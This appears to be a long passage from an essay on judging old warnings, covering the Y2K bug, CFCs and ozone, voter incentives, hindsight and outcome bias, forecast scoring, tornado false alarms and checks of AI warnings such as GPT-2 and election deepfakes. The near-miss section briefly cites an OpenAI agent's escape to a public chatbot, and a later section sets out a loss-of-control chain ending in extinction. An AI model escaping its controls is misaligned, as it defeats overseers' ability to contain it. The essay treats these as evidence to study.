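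Surveys before January 2000 found that more than 70% of American companies had already experienced faults caused by the Y2K bug, nearly all without the public noticing. Quiggin and his opponents can both cite this finding, because it shows that the bug was widespread and that companies could usually fix it quickly once it caused a fault.

In late 1998 and early 1999, experts projected that 2% to 3% of embedded chips would fail. By the last quarter of 1999, testing suggested a rate of 0.001%, at least two thousand times lower. A "failure" often meant only that a machine recorded the wrong date. The international centre complained that people too often forgot to ask "So what?" when they heard that some equipment wasn't ready.

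Some failures happened despite the repairs. A system that processed data from US spy satellites malfunctioned, according to Route Fifty's *Agency IT chiefs exhale as systems sail into 2000* (2000), and Postal Service computers printed the wrong date on receipts. Nextgov's *Y2K global glitch list complete* (2000) mentions minor problems at two Spanish nuclear reactors and faulty credit card transactions. The Senate committee also reported delayed Medicare payments, trouble with emergency telephone lines in several places and an outage at the Hong Kong Futures Exchange. These incidents show that the bug could reach important systems, but staff corrected most of them quickly, as Quiggin would have predicted.

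Waiting to fix a system until it fails works only if somebody notices the failure. People notice within hours when a payroll system stops on payday, but they can miss a plausible wrong number until it has done harm. In Sheffield, England, a hospital computer miscalculated the ages of pregnant women for months in 2000, and more than 150 of them received wrong estimates of their chance of having a baby with Down's syndrome.

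#### Advocates who could not lose

Quiggin attributed the scale of the repair to the incentives of the people who decided on it. A manager who recommended waiting would save the company some money if all went well but take the blame if anything broke, while one who recommended a full repair was safe either way, because if nothing broke, the manager could credit the repair. Fear of lawsuits made the imbalance worse, especially in the United States, and Quiggin thought this helped explain why the panic was mostly confined to English-speaking countries.

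Quiggin concluded that advocates of repair could never be proved wrong. That is true of their reputations inside organisations that made the repairs, but many of them also predicted trouble in places that had not, and those predictions could be tested. If Italy's banks had collapsed, Quiggin would have been badly wrong. The banks did not collapse, which should count against the people who expected them to.

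Few officials wanted to find out whether the Y2K spending had been necessary. Australia's national effort cost an estimated A$12 billion, but the government project office's 17-page report on it did not try to compare costs and benefits. Most of the people who did offer a verdict had a stake in it. The Senate committee, which found that the spending was justified, had spent two years urging people to act. Robin Guenier, who ran Taskforce 2000, defended the spending in *Y2K aftermath* as sensible insurance. Quiggin also had a stake, since he had called the danger exaggerated in newspaper articles in 1999.

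Their concessions are therefore more informative than their conclusions. Guenier admitted that the bug was perhaps not as big a threat as it had seemed, because it was hard to believe that every organisation had finished on time and missed nothing. The international centre conceded that embedded chips had been mostly harmless. Quiggin accepted that repair was right for systems that critically depended on correct dates.

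#### A verdict by type of system

| System | Main evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Large payroll, benefits and banking systems | They use dates constantly; repair teams found many faults | True warning, though nobody knows how long the disruption would have lasted |
| Laboratories, navigation and other systems where delay or error is dangerous | Specific faults found; some failures despite repair | True warning for some systems; repair in advance was justified |
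| Small firms and schools | Few problems even without repair | Real fault, but minor harm; fixing on failure was enough |
| Embedded chips in lifts, power stations and household devices | A failure rate of about 0.001%, mostly with trivial effects | Largely a false alarm |
| Collapse of society through chain reactions | No sign of it anywhere, including in countries that did little | False alarm, as far as anyone can tell |

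The first row is based partly on the international centre's judgement that many financial and business systems would have stopped completely without repair. The centre had an interest in saying so. But the claim fits how such programs work, and the programmers who disagreed with Quiggin reported the same thing from their own workplaces.

These verdicts concern the danger, not whether the spending was wise. In 1998 nobody knew that embedded chips would be so harmless. A better criticism is that organisations didn't adjust as the news improved. Guenier wrote, apparently as a point in their favour, that he knew of no major organisation that had scaled its project down as it learned more. But some of the money was not wasted even where the bug was trivial, because it paid for computers that companies would soon have bought anyway and for their first complete lists of the systems they owned.

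A company could test whether repairs were needed by keeping an unrepaired copy of its payroll program, setting the clock to January 2000 and seeing what happened. Many testers did something like this, but most private organisations kept their detailed results to themselves for legal and commercial reasons. Publishing a sample of the results would have provided better evidence at the time and settled much of the argument.

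### The ozone damage that did not happen

Researchers have a much better idea of what would have happened if governments had ignored the warnings about CFCs. They used models of the atmosphere to simulate a world without the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that restricted these chemicals. They had no unprotected country to use as a comparison, because CFCs spread through the whole atmosphere wherever people release them.

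*What would have happened to the ozone layer* (Newman, Oman and colleagues, 2009) simulated a world in which production of ozone-destroying chemicals kept growing by 3% a year, using a model that combined atmospheric chemistry with winds and temperatures. The simulated world lost 17% of its ozone by 2020 and 67% by 2065, compared with 1980. By 2060, sunburn-causing ultraviolet radiation had more than doubled during summer in the northern middle latitudes, where most Europeans and North Americans live. The actual ozone loss, averaged over the globe, has been only a few per cent.

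This estimate is stronger than any claim about the year 2000 bug, partly because chemists can measure in a laboratory how quickly chlorine destroys ozone, and the reaction is the same everywhere. Software has no comparable law, so finding a fault in one payroll program is little help in predicting faults in another. Researchers can also run an atmospheric model with the actual emissions and compare the results with measured ozone. If the two match, there is more reason to trust the model's estimate of what would have happened if the warning had been ignored.

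The damage had also begun before the treaty took effect, and scientists had already traced the huge Antarctic ozone hole to chlorine. After governments restricted the chemicals, atmospheric chlorine peaked in the 1990s and then slowly fell. The evidence therefore supported the warning both when people were adding to the problem and when they were reducing it.

The estimate's weakest assumptions are about human behaviour. It assumes that production would have grown 3% a year, doubling about every 23 years, but nobody knows whether demand would have grown that fast. It is also hard to believe governments would have done nothing for eighty years while people burned in the sun. The 67% is a forecast of the chemicals' effect if nobody had ever restricted them, which is not the most likely alternative. A more realistic one might be a treaty ten years later, which would have prevented less damage.

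Later work looked at a shorter period, so it depended much less on guesses about demand in the distant future. In 2015, Martyn Chipperfield and colleagues used actual weather to estimate how much the treaty had achieved by 2013. They found that without it, the Antarctic hole would have been 40% larger, and a deep hole would have opened over the Arctic in the unusually cold spring of 2011. These results make it very hard to argue that the ozone layer was never in danger, as people who no longer hear about it sometimes do.

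### What voters reward

If people don't notice when a disaster is prevented, politicians have little reason to prevent one. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, tested this using American presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. For each county, they compared the vote for the president's party with federal spending there on natural disaster relief and preparedness over the previous three years.

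| | Relief | Preparedness |
|---|---|---|
| Average federal spending per year | $3.05 billion | $195 million |
| Effect on the president's party | Gains about 0.8 percentage points if spending rises from $1 to $10 per person | No detectable gain |
| Cost of one extra vote | About $27,000 | No detectable gain to buy |
| Effect on later damage | None detected | $1 prevents about $7 of damage in one four-year election cycle, and about $15 in all |

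The government was spending about 16 times as much on disaster relief, which won votes, as on preparedness, which prevented damage. Healy and Malhotra estimated that spending an extra dollar per person on preparedness, or $291 million in total, would have left the country about $4 billion better off. They acknowledged that this figure is probably too high, because a government presumably funds the most useful projects first.

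Their results fit the preparedness paradox, but they don't prove that it is the cause. Voters rewarded relief payments to individuals but gave no detectable credit for relief that benefited everyone, such as money for clearing debris, even though its results were easy to see. Voters may therefore just be responding to money they receive themselves. Hardly any preparedness money went to individuals, so it is difficult to tell whether voters ignore prevention because they can't see the damage it avoids or because nobody pays them directly.

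*The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024) challenged the idea that the public doesn't care about prevention. In a 2021 survey of 2,932 Americans, 69% wanted the government to put prevention ahead of relief and only 20% wanted the reverse. Most still preferred prevention after reading arguments for the other side. The paper also found that ballot measures to fund prevention, a harder test of support than a survey, passed as often as other measures did.

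Both studies can be right. Voters may want prevention and still not reward it, because they never hear who paid for the levee that held. Route Fifty's *Why People Resist Disaster Preparedness Spending* (2021) describes another study, which found that people opposed such spending because they lacked information about its benefits, not because they lacked personal experience with disasters. If so, politicians could earn more credit for prevention by publicising it. Healy and Malhotra found a hint of this in a federal programme of the late 1990s that involved local businesses and community leaders in preparing for disasters. The president's party did somewhat better in the counties that took part, although other differences between the counties could explain that.

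Public attention fades even after a catastrophe. In late 2006, the year after Hurricane Katrina, 30% of New Orleans residents named repairing the levees and pumps as one of the top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, 2% of the city's voters called flood protection their top concern. The questions were not quite the same, but the drop is too large to be explained by wording alone.

These incentives affect both the people who issue warnings and the officials who receive them. People may remember someone as an alarmist if their warning leads to successful prevention, but admire their foresight if everyone ignores the warning and the disaster happens. Someone who mainly wants to be admired would therefore do best to give a true warning that nobody acts on. An official who acts on a warning has to spend money now for a benefit that voters may not notice and that may come under a successor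 from another party.

Incentives can also lead people to prepare too much. If Quiggin is right, managers did so for the year 2000 bug because the deadline was fixed and a lawyer could easily have identified who had failed to act. We should therefore expect too much preparation for dangers that have a date and an obvious culprit. We should expect too little when a danger has neither, as when a levee breaks after thirty years of neglect and the blame is spread over many people.

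### When a failed prediction is excused as a success

The preparedness paradox can also be used as an excuse. Anyone whose predicted disaster doesn't happen can say the warning worked. If nobody seems to have acted on it, they can say people must have acted quietly.

In November 1999, Guenier's organisation thought Italy was so badly prepared for Y2K that travellers should stay away. After the new year passed quietly, he wrote that Italy's government and large companies certainly hadn't ignored the problem. He may have been right both times, since the Senate committee also thought that a lot of repair work happened at the last minute. But he offered this explanation only after the prediction had failed, and he could have offered it for any country where nothing went wrong.

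Someone who claims that a heeded warning prevented a disaster should be able to show four things:

1. **A condition stated in advance.** The original warning said what would happen without action, and what action would be enough. A condition added afterwards can rescue any prediction.
2. **Action that could have worked.** People did what the warning asked, early enough and on a large enough scale to affect the danger. A pledge or a new committee is not enough.
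3. **A hazard somebody has measured.** There is direct evidence of the danger, such as chlorine in the stratosphere or a faulty program that fails in a test. The evidence should also show that the fault would have caused harm, and roughly how much.
4. **A comparison that could have gone the other way.** Places that did less suffered more, or a model that has passed other tests predicts the harm. If places that did nothing were fine, the claimant needs independent evidence of what protected them.

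The warning about CFCs easily meets the last three conditions, and DuPont's critics had stated the first one years before the treaty. The year 2000 warnings meet them for some large business systems but not for lifts or microwave ovens. An AI company that credits its safeguards with preventing a catastrophe would have to produce records of what the safeguards stopped, and ideally let outsiders test the same model with the safeguards removed. If it could show only that it worked hard on safety and that nothing terrible happened, it would still be unclear whether the warning was justified.

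## Errors people make when they judge a warning afterwards

Anyone who judges an old warning knows how things turned out, and this can distort their judgement in two ways. Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an outcome, once we know it, as more predictable than it was. Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by its result instead of by what the decision-maker knew at the time.

### Hindsight bias

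The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated hindsight bias in 1975, in a paper that a medical journal later reprinted as *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003). He gave students in Israel short accounts of unfamiliar events, such as the war between Britain and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, and asked how likely each of four outcomes had been. One group read no ending, and four other groups each read a different ending presented as true. Students who read no ending gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while those who read that the British won gave it 57%. For a Gurkha victory, which never happened, the average was 21% among students who read no ending and 38% among those who read that the Gurkhas won. In all 24 comparisons across the events, students rated an outcome as more likely if they had read that it happened, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

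Some of that increase could be reasonable, because we can learn something about an event's causes from its outcome. Fischhoff therefore asked other students to answer as if they did not know the ending. Their estimates for the reported ending were still 9.2 points too high. Students who were asked to guess the answers of people who hadn't read an ending guessed 8.7 points too high.

The ending also changed which facts seemed important to the students. Those who thought the British had won gave more weight to a sentence about British officers learning caution after defeats. Similarly, if an AI system causes a disaster, one worried email among thousands may look like an obvious signal that managers ignored.

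Hindsight bias is probably smaller than its reputation suggests. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 95 studies and found an average effect of 0.39 standard deviations. *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991), an earlier analysis of 122 studies, reported a correlation of 0.17, about the same size, and called it small. Both found larger effects for almanac questions (such as the distance between two cities), and judging a warning is more like judging a real event.

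Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a record of replications, lists two failures and one success, which had 890 participants and an effect of 0.60. In one of the failures, *Hindsight Bias* (2025), Seda and colleagues tested 431 Brazilians and found no significant difference, though pooling all the comparisons gave a small effect of 0.12.

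People's interests can affect the direction of hindsight bias. *Hindsight Bias* (Roese and Vohs, 2012) reviews evidence that people who had some control over a bad outcome tend to say they could not have foreseen it, while bystanders tend to say they knew it would happen. After an AI accident, we should therefore expect the developer to call it unforeseeable and its critics to call it obvious, whatever the earlier evidence was.

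Fischhoff's review, *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), concludes that warning people about hindsight bias has no discernible effect. Roese and Vohs recommend "consider the opposite", which means explaining how things could have turned out differently. In one study, doctors who gave a reason for each possible diagnosis showed less bias about the correct one, though they still showed some. Two or three alternatives work best, because people who struggle to think of ten may decide that the alternatives were never plausible. Guilbault and colleagues found that the bias was no smaller in studies that tried to reduce it, but they grouped all the methods together, so one could work even if most don't. A dated record of what people expected is safer than any mental exercise, because it doesn't rely on their memories.

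### Outcome bias

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate 15 medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). One case described a 55-year-old man with chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from it. His doctor decided to operate, and students rated that decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. Across all the matched cases, students rated decisions an average of 0.70 points higher when the outcome was success.

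The students knew the odds, so the result gave them no further evidence about whether the doctor had chosen well. Of the eight students the researchers asked, seven said outcomes should not count but still showed the bias.

*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the bypass case with 692 people and found a much larger effect, between 0.77 and 1.1 standard deviations. Each person saw only one version, so nobody could copy an earlier answer, as some of the original students had. Even among people who said outcomes should not count, the effect was 0.64 standard deviations. Outcome bias therefore has stronger support than hindsight bias, at least in this kind of case.

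Outcomes can be fair evidence when the judge doesn't know what the decision-maker knew. Baron and Hershey say this is especially true when decision-makers have a motive to deceive the people evaluating them. AI companies often fit this description. If a company releases a model that its tests showed to be risky, and keeps the results secret, an accident is some evidence that the tests looked bad. Once the results are public, people should judge the decision by them rather than by the accident.

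### What one outcome can show

Suppose one forecaster gives a disaster a 1% chance and another gives it 10%. If it doesn't happen, the likelihood ratio is 0.99/0.90, or 1.1, in favor of the first forecaster. A listener who trusted both equally should now put the chance that the first was right at 52%. If the disaster does happen, the ratio is 10 to 1 in favor of the second, and the listener should put the chance that the second was right at 91%.

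If one forecaster gives each of a series of independent disasters a 10% chance and another gives each a 1% chance, about 24 disasters in a row would have to fail to occur before the record favoured the second forecaster by 10 to 1. Ten independent warnings that each correctly give a 10% chance will all come to nothing about 35% of the time (0.9^10). A commentator's list of ten failed predictions of doom is therefore very weak evidence against the forecasters if each prediction gave a 10% chance, but very strong evidence if each gave 90%.

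Fischhoff made a similar point about estimates of the chance of nuclear war in the 1960s. Because no nuclear war happened, we know that an estimate of 100% was wrong, but nobody can prove that an estimate of 7% or 98.6% was wrong.

With many forecasts, we can check calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. For a well-calibrated forecaster, about one in ten of the events given a 10% chance will happen. The Brier score, a fuller measure of accuracy, is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). Lower scores are better.

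Here are the scores of four forecasters who each assess the same ten dangers:

| Forecast | Score if one danger comes true | Score if none does |
|---|---|---|
| 1% for every danger | 0.098 | 0.0001 |
| 10% for every danger | 0.090 | 0.010 |
| 90% for every danger | 0.730 | 0.810 |
| 55% for one danger (the one that comes true, if any does) and 5% for the rest | 0.023 | 0.033 |

If one danger comes true, the second forecaster is perfectly calibrated, but the fourth does much better by picking out the most likely danger. A forecaster who gives every danger the same probability can be well calibrated and still not help anyone decide which to prepare for.

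The Brier score can also hide the most important difference between forecasts. The first two forecasters get nearly the same score when one danger comes true, but a government might reasonably ignore a 1% chance of a disaster and spend heavily to prevent a 10% chance.

### Why justified warnings often come to nothing

Whether a warning justifies action depends on the costs as well as the probability. Suppose a precaution costs 1 and fully prevents a harm that would cost 50. Without the precaution, the expected loss is 50 times the probability of harm, so acting is right if the probability is above 1/50, or 2%. (If the precaution prevents only half of the harm, the threshold is 4%.)

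Suppose people receive 100 warnings of this kind, each with a 5% chance of coming true. Acting on all of them costs 100 and prevents about five harms, which would have cost 250 in total. This is the right policy, even though about 95 of the precautions will turn out to have been unnecessary. An auditor who looked at a single precaution would probably conclude that the money was wasted.

The two forecasters scored almost equally, but they would give very different advice here. If one of their ten dangers comes true, someone who trusted the 10% forecaster has spent 10 on precautions, while someone who trusted the 1% forecaster took none and has lost 50.

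This reasoning can also let an interested party justify almost any precaution by claiming a large enough harm, so the estimates of cost and probability need as much scrutiny as the warning. A precaution that costs 30 instead of 1 is worthwhile only if the probability of the harm is above 60%.

Tornado warnings are a good example because there are thousands of them and somebody checks each one. The US National Weather Service counts a false alarm whenever no tornado follows a warning, even if the storm could easily have produced one. By that measure, 76% of its tornado warnings in 2003 were false alarms. Claims Journal (2017) reports about the same rate for the decade before the 2007 tornado in Greensburg, Kansas, and about 73% for the decade after. The service had meanwhile switched from warning entire counties to warning smaller areas in the path of a storm.

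Tornado warnings that are wrong three times in four can still be well worth heeding, because going to the basement for half an hour takes little effort. But the chance that a tornado hits any particular house in the warned area is much lower than one in four, because most tornadoes damage only a small part of that area.

Forecasters could reduce their false alarms by warning only about the most obvious storms, but then they would miss more tornadoes. Bewley, Brinson and colleagues (2025) found in *Independent Evaluation of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration’s National Weather Service* that the service had met its false alarm target, currently at most 71%, in nine of the previous twelve years. Over the same period, it consistently missed its targets for the share of tornadoes it warned about and for how early it warned. If we judged the service by false alarms alone, we would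 think it was doing well.

Barnes, Gruntfest and colleagues argued in *False Alarms and Close Calls* (2007) that the official measure is also too crude. If a tornado touches down just outside the warned area, the warning counts as a false alarm, just as if the sky had stayed clear. They proposed counting close calls separately, which gives forecasters credit for recognising a dangerous storm. A similar category would be useful for technology warnings. If someone predicts that an AI system will shut down a power grid, and it breaks into the control system but goes no further, the prediction has not been proved right, but it has done much better than if nothing had happened. The judge should decide in advance what counts as close, since almost any bad news can look like a close call afterwards.

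### The cry wolf effect

In Aesop's fable, a shepherd boy raises false alarms for fun until the villagers ignore him, and then a wolf comes. Many officials worry that honest false alarms also destroy trust, and that people will then ignore a later warning that is correct.

The strongest evidence for this comes from tornado deaths. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), by the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter, compared American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. It found that, after allowing for other differences such as the tornado's strength, a tornado killed 12% to 29% more people where the recent local false alarm rate was one standard deviation higher. Joseph Trainor and colleagues found in 2015 that people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to protect themselves after a warning.

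JungKyu Rhys Lim, Brooke Liu and Michael Egnoto surveyed 4,162 residents of the south-eastern United States for *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019). Neither the local false alarm rate nor the number of warnings predicted whether people would take shelter. People who believed false alarms were more common were more likely to say they would take protective action.

Deaths are a better measure than survey answers, but counties with many false alarms may also differ in ways that Simmons and Sutter could not measure. Both surveys found that people's beliefs about the false alarm rate hardly matched the actual rate. If false alarms do make people careless, they probably do so through vague impressions, since few people keep count. The evidence suggests that a cry wolf effect exists for tornadoes, but it is too mixed to justify withholding a warning that is otherwise worth giving.

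Losing trust can also be the right response. If someone predicts three independent disasters with 90% confidence each and none occurs, listeners should stop believing that person's numbers, because the chance of that result was one in a thousand if the estimates were right. But if someone gives 20 independent warnings of 5% each and nothing happens, that is unremarkable, because it would happen about 36% of the time even if every estimate was right. When people say only that something "could" happen, listeners can't tell these cases apart and may end up trusting them too little or too much.

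### Near misses

A near miss is an event that could have ended in disaster but did not, at least partly by luck. Pieces of insulating foam had struck the space shuttle on many flights before one fatally damaged *Columbia* in 2003. Each safe landing made the strikes look more like a maintenance problem than a danger to the crew.

In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley asked participants to rate the manager of a space mission. Participants rated a manager whose mission had avoided failure only by luck about as highly as one whose mission had gone smoothly, and much higher than one whose mission had failed. People who knew about earlier near misses also made riskier choices than others, because the danger felt smaller to them.

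In later work with Matthew Cronin, Dillon and Tinsley found that people who saw a near miss as a disaster that didn't happen took more risks afterwards, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened took more precautions. Interested parties can exploit this by choosing how to describe an event. After an accident that hurts nobody, a company can say "our safeguards worked" and a campaigner can say "we were minutes from catastrophe," even if both are relying on the same log file.

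Neither reading is right in general. A near miss shows that the first part of a dangerous sequence can happen, but it is also weak evidence that the last part often doesn't follow. It takes many near misses to show that the last part is unlikely. If each foam strike had a 3% chance of destroying the shuttle, 100 strikes in a row would still be harmless about 5% of the time.

It helps to ask what stopped the harm and whether it would do so again. For example, an OpenAI agent reached a public chatbot in September 2026. The incident is partly reassuring if an alarm that works on every such escape alerted the staff. It is much less reassuring if somebody happened to be looking at the right screen, or if the agent could have done serious damage but had no reason to try.

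### Judging the wrong claim

People often judge a warning by its headline because they have forgotten the actual claim. People can misremember even their own forecasts. In a study that Fischhoff describes, people estimated the chances of various events, such as a meeting with Chairman Mao, before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972. Weeks or months later, they remembered their estimates as higher than they had been for events they thought had happened, and lower for events they thought had not. Many events they had called very unlikely did happen, but they remembered almost no such surprises.

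We are unlikely to remember other people's forecasts any better, particularly if we read them in a newspaper. We forget the probabilities and conditions first. If no AI model has fully trained its successor by the end of 2028, many people will remember that Jack Clark said one would, although his estimate left up to a 40% chance that none would. The best-known AI example is probably the popular memory that OpenAI called its 2019 language model GPT-2 too dangerous to release.

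A second mistake is to judge a whole camp by its most extreme member. Suppose one campaigner says there is a 95% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030, and nine others say 5%. If no catastrophe happens by then, the first forecast was far off, and the other nine were slightly more accurate than a forecast of 10%. A headline that "the doomers were wrong" would treat all ten alike. Similarly, after the year 2000 bug, people ridiculed programmers who had warned about payroll systems along with those who had predicted the collapse of society.

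The most extreme forecaster attracts the most attention, before and after the predicted date. Critics like to quote an opponent who is easy to refute, and journalists like a dramatic prediction. After a disaster, the same person may look like a prophet, even if dozens of their earlier predictions failed. Skeptics are also judged by the most extreme among them, so people who called the disaster unlikely are blamed as if they had called it impossible.

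It is sometimes fair to hold a group responsible for an extreme claim, for instance if its leaders repeated it or used it to raise money. In such cases, the evidence that the group is responsible is what its leaders said.

### Extinction warnings

If a warning of human extinction came true, nobody would be left to score it, so these forecasts can only be scored if humanity survives. A forecaster who said 10% will then have a worse Brier score than one who said 0%, however great the danger was. Forecasters can therefore improve their scores by denying a risk they believe is real, although Brier scoring normally rewards them for stating their true beliefs.

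People can test such a warning in advance only by checking the intermediate steps it predicts. Suppose someone thinks there is a 60% chance that AI models will train their successors, a 20% chance that people then lose control of them, and a 50% chance that this leads to extinction. Multiplying these gives 6%. If the first step happens, the total rises to 10%, but the other two estimates remain just as uncertain. If it hasn't happened by the expected date, the warning may be wrong or merely early, so the forecaster should have said which result would count as a failure.

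An intermediate prediction is a useful test only if people who doubt the danger expect something different. If both sides give a 90% chance that AI will write most software, neither gains support when it does. The prediction that misalignment will become more common as models build their successors is a better test, because Marina Favaro and Jack Clark's mechanism implies it and many sceptics would bet against it. If that prediction had a 70% chance of coming true when the danger is real and a 20% chance when it is not, seeing it come true would raise a listener's estimate of the danger from 5% to about 16%, and seeing it fail would lower the estimate to about 2%.

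## AI warnings old enough to be checked

Most AI warnings are about systems that nobody has built yet, but a few have had time to come true or fail. Four of the best known are about a language model that OpenAI held back in 2019, fake videos and recordings in the 2024 elections, the loss of junior office jobs, and an Anthropic model unusually good at hacking.

### GPT-2

On February 14, 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue almost any text a user typed in, but released only a version about 8% of the full size. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) cited "concerns about malicious applications of the technology" as the reason. It said people might use such models to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, fill social media with abusive or fake posts, and automate spam and phishing. It gave no probability or date for any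 of this.

OpenAI hedged more than people remember when it withheld the full GPT-2 model. It called the decision an experiment, wrote that "we are not sure that it is the right decision today", and admitted that other researchers could reproduce the model. It hoped only to limit how many groups did so at first and to give people time to discuss the implications.

The phrase "too dangerous to release" does not appear in OpenAI's announcement. The Next Web complained about the headlines, which followed an embargoed email from OpenAI to selected journalists. The email gave the same cautious reason as the announcement, so journalists added most of the exaggeration. But an organisation that tells the press it is withholding a model for safety reasons can guess what the headlines will look like.

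OpenAI stood to gain from the attention. The announcement ended with a recruitment pitch, and less than a month later OpenAI set up a profit-making arm to raise more money. The digital rights group EFF criticised OpenAI for hinting at dangers without backing them up. But some of the surprise was genuine. In KDnuggets' *OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), a former OpenAI intern recalled searching a model's output for a single plausible sentence in late 2016, and being "pretty shocked" by GPT-2's story about English-speaking unicorns.

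OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 in May and August and the full model in November. Meanwhile, outside researchers tested it. In a survey by a Cornell team, people gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, barely more than the 6.72 they gave the next largest version. A team at the Middlebury Institute trained versions that wrote propaganda for four extremist ideologies. GPT-2 could therefore do some of what OpenAI had feared, but OpenAI reported in November that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

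That finding was weak evidence when OpenAI published it, because the full model had not been public. Withholding the model gave only partial protection, though. *How to Share Dangerous AI*, a newsletter article about OpenAI's August progress report, mentions five other groups that had already replicated it. After November anyone could download the full model, and no known wave of fraud or fake news followed. Some misuse may have gone unnoticed, since OpenAI's own detector missed about 5% of GPT-2's text and the company thought it too unreliable to use alone. But large-scale harm would have been hard to miss, so the warning was a false alarm about GPT-2 itself.

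OpenAI was more accurate about the technology. It wrote in February 2019 that it expected such concerns to grow, and in November that misuse would become more likely as models became more coherent. Two experiments from 2026 support the general worry. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was better than debate champions at persuading people and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla had a chatbot secretly argue against 3,160 people's views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Eight weeks of this moved opinion by the equivalent of only 1 percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21.

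Those results fit OpenAI's general concern better than its examples. It worried mostly about large-scale deception, but AI now seems most persuasive when it argues openly with one person at a time. Calling the warning "early" is also generous, since it gave no date, but OpenAI deserves some credit for saying that the problem would grow before GPT-2 proved harmless.

The warning was therefore wrong about this model but right about later ones. Withholding the model for nine months was a precaution that did little harm, even if it achieved little. The greater harm may be that the headline now gives people an easy reason to dismiss later warnings.

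### Election deepfakes

In January 2024, the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2024*, drawing on a survey of about 1,500 experts, ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk of the next two years. The Forum noted that close to three billion people would be voting in that period, and argued that false information "may undermine the legitimacy of newly elected governments". One of the main reasons for concern was easy access to AI that could make deepfakes, which are realistic videos, images or recordings of things that never happened.

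The Forum produced the report with an insurer and a company that sells advice on risk, so its partners had some incentive to worry readers. AI companies also issued warnings. Sam Altman had told the US Senate in May 2023 that AI's ability to manipulate voters was among his greatest concerns, although his company sold the technology.

An example appeared within two weeks. Just before New Hampshire's primary, thousands of voters received a phone call in which an imitation of Joe Biden's voice urged them not to vote. Biden won the primary easily. A political consultant had commissioned the call, and the US communications regulator later fined him $6 million.

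Governments and companies took some precautions. The regulator confirmed in February that calls using AI-generated voices without consent were illegal, and about 20 technology companies promised to detect and label deceptive election content. OpenAI said that ChatGPT refused more than 250,000 requests for images of the American candidates in the month before the November election. Many of those requests were probably for jokes, and the figure doesn't measure how many deceptions the refusals prevented.

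The later counts were much less alarming than the forecasts:

- The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 cases of AI use in the year's elections. In half of them, nobody had intended to deceive. They judged that the deceptive half would have been cheap to imitate without AI.
- Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers identified around the major elections. Meta had an obvious interest in a low number, and fact-checkers don't see everything.
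- Researchers at Britain's Alan Turing Institute found no evidence that AI-generated disinformation had measurably changed the American result. They added that there was too little data on how such content affects voters.

The precautions can't explain all of this. Labels and refusals covered only some products, and anyone could make a deepfake with a freely available tool. Kapoor and Narayanan's explanation seems better. They argue that people who spread political falsehoods already had misleading captions and crudely edited clips, which worked well enough on audiences who wanted to believe them. If so, more deepfakes would have made little difference, and the forecasters misjudged how the harm would happen.

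Fakes have improved in more recent elections, but there is little new evidence that their effects have grown. Days before Ireland's presidential election in October 2025, a fake news bulletin showed the candidate Catherine Connolly withdrawing from the race. She won with 63% of the vote. American parties were by then using deepfakes openly in their advertising. That same month, the Republican Party's Senate campaign committee published a deepfake of the Democratic leader Chuck Schumer speaking words he had really said, but only to a print reporter.

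The best evidence for the Forum's broader claim comes from Romania, where the constitutional court annulled the first round of a presidential election in late 2024 after the intelligence services described a coordinated campaign on TikTok. But the accusations were mainly about networks of accounts and undisclosed payments to influencers rather than deepfakes.

Deepfakes deceived some voters in 2024, but the predicted disruption was largely a false alarm. This conclusion applies only to that year's elections. A well-timed fake could still matter in a race decided by a few thousand votes, and the persuasion experiments suggest that chatbots may eventually be a bigger problem than videos.

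### Half of entry-level office jobs

In May 2025 Dario Amodei told Axios, in the reporters' summary, that AI could "wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs" and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. The closest direct quotation describes a scenario in which cancer is cured, the economy grows by 10% a year "and 20% of people don't have jobs". Neither version includes a probability.

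This warning fits the sales argument better than talk of extinction does, because many employers would pay for a product that does the work of junior staff. Amodei gave the interview after a day on stage promoting Claude 4. He also suggested taxing AI companies' revenue at perhaps 3%, which he said was "not in my economic interest". The suggestion goes only mildly against his interest, because it costs him nothing until a government tries to introduce the tax.

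Anthropic published plans in June 2026 for unemployment of 5%, 10% and higher, and pledged $350 million towards solutions, according to Gizmodo. Neither Anthropic nor the government has yet done anything large enough to have kept unemployment down by several percentage points, so the outcome is a fairly direct test of the forecast.

#### The data so far

American unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, slightly lower than when Amodei spoke. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, explains that the latest fall came even though employers cut 6,000 jobs, because people who stop looking for work no longer count as unemployed. The labour force had shrunk by 1 million in a year, to about 170 million people. Even if AI had driven out all of those who left and they still counted as unemployed, the rate would be only about 4.6%. Reaching 10% would take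 roughly 10 million more unemployed people.

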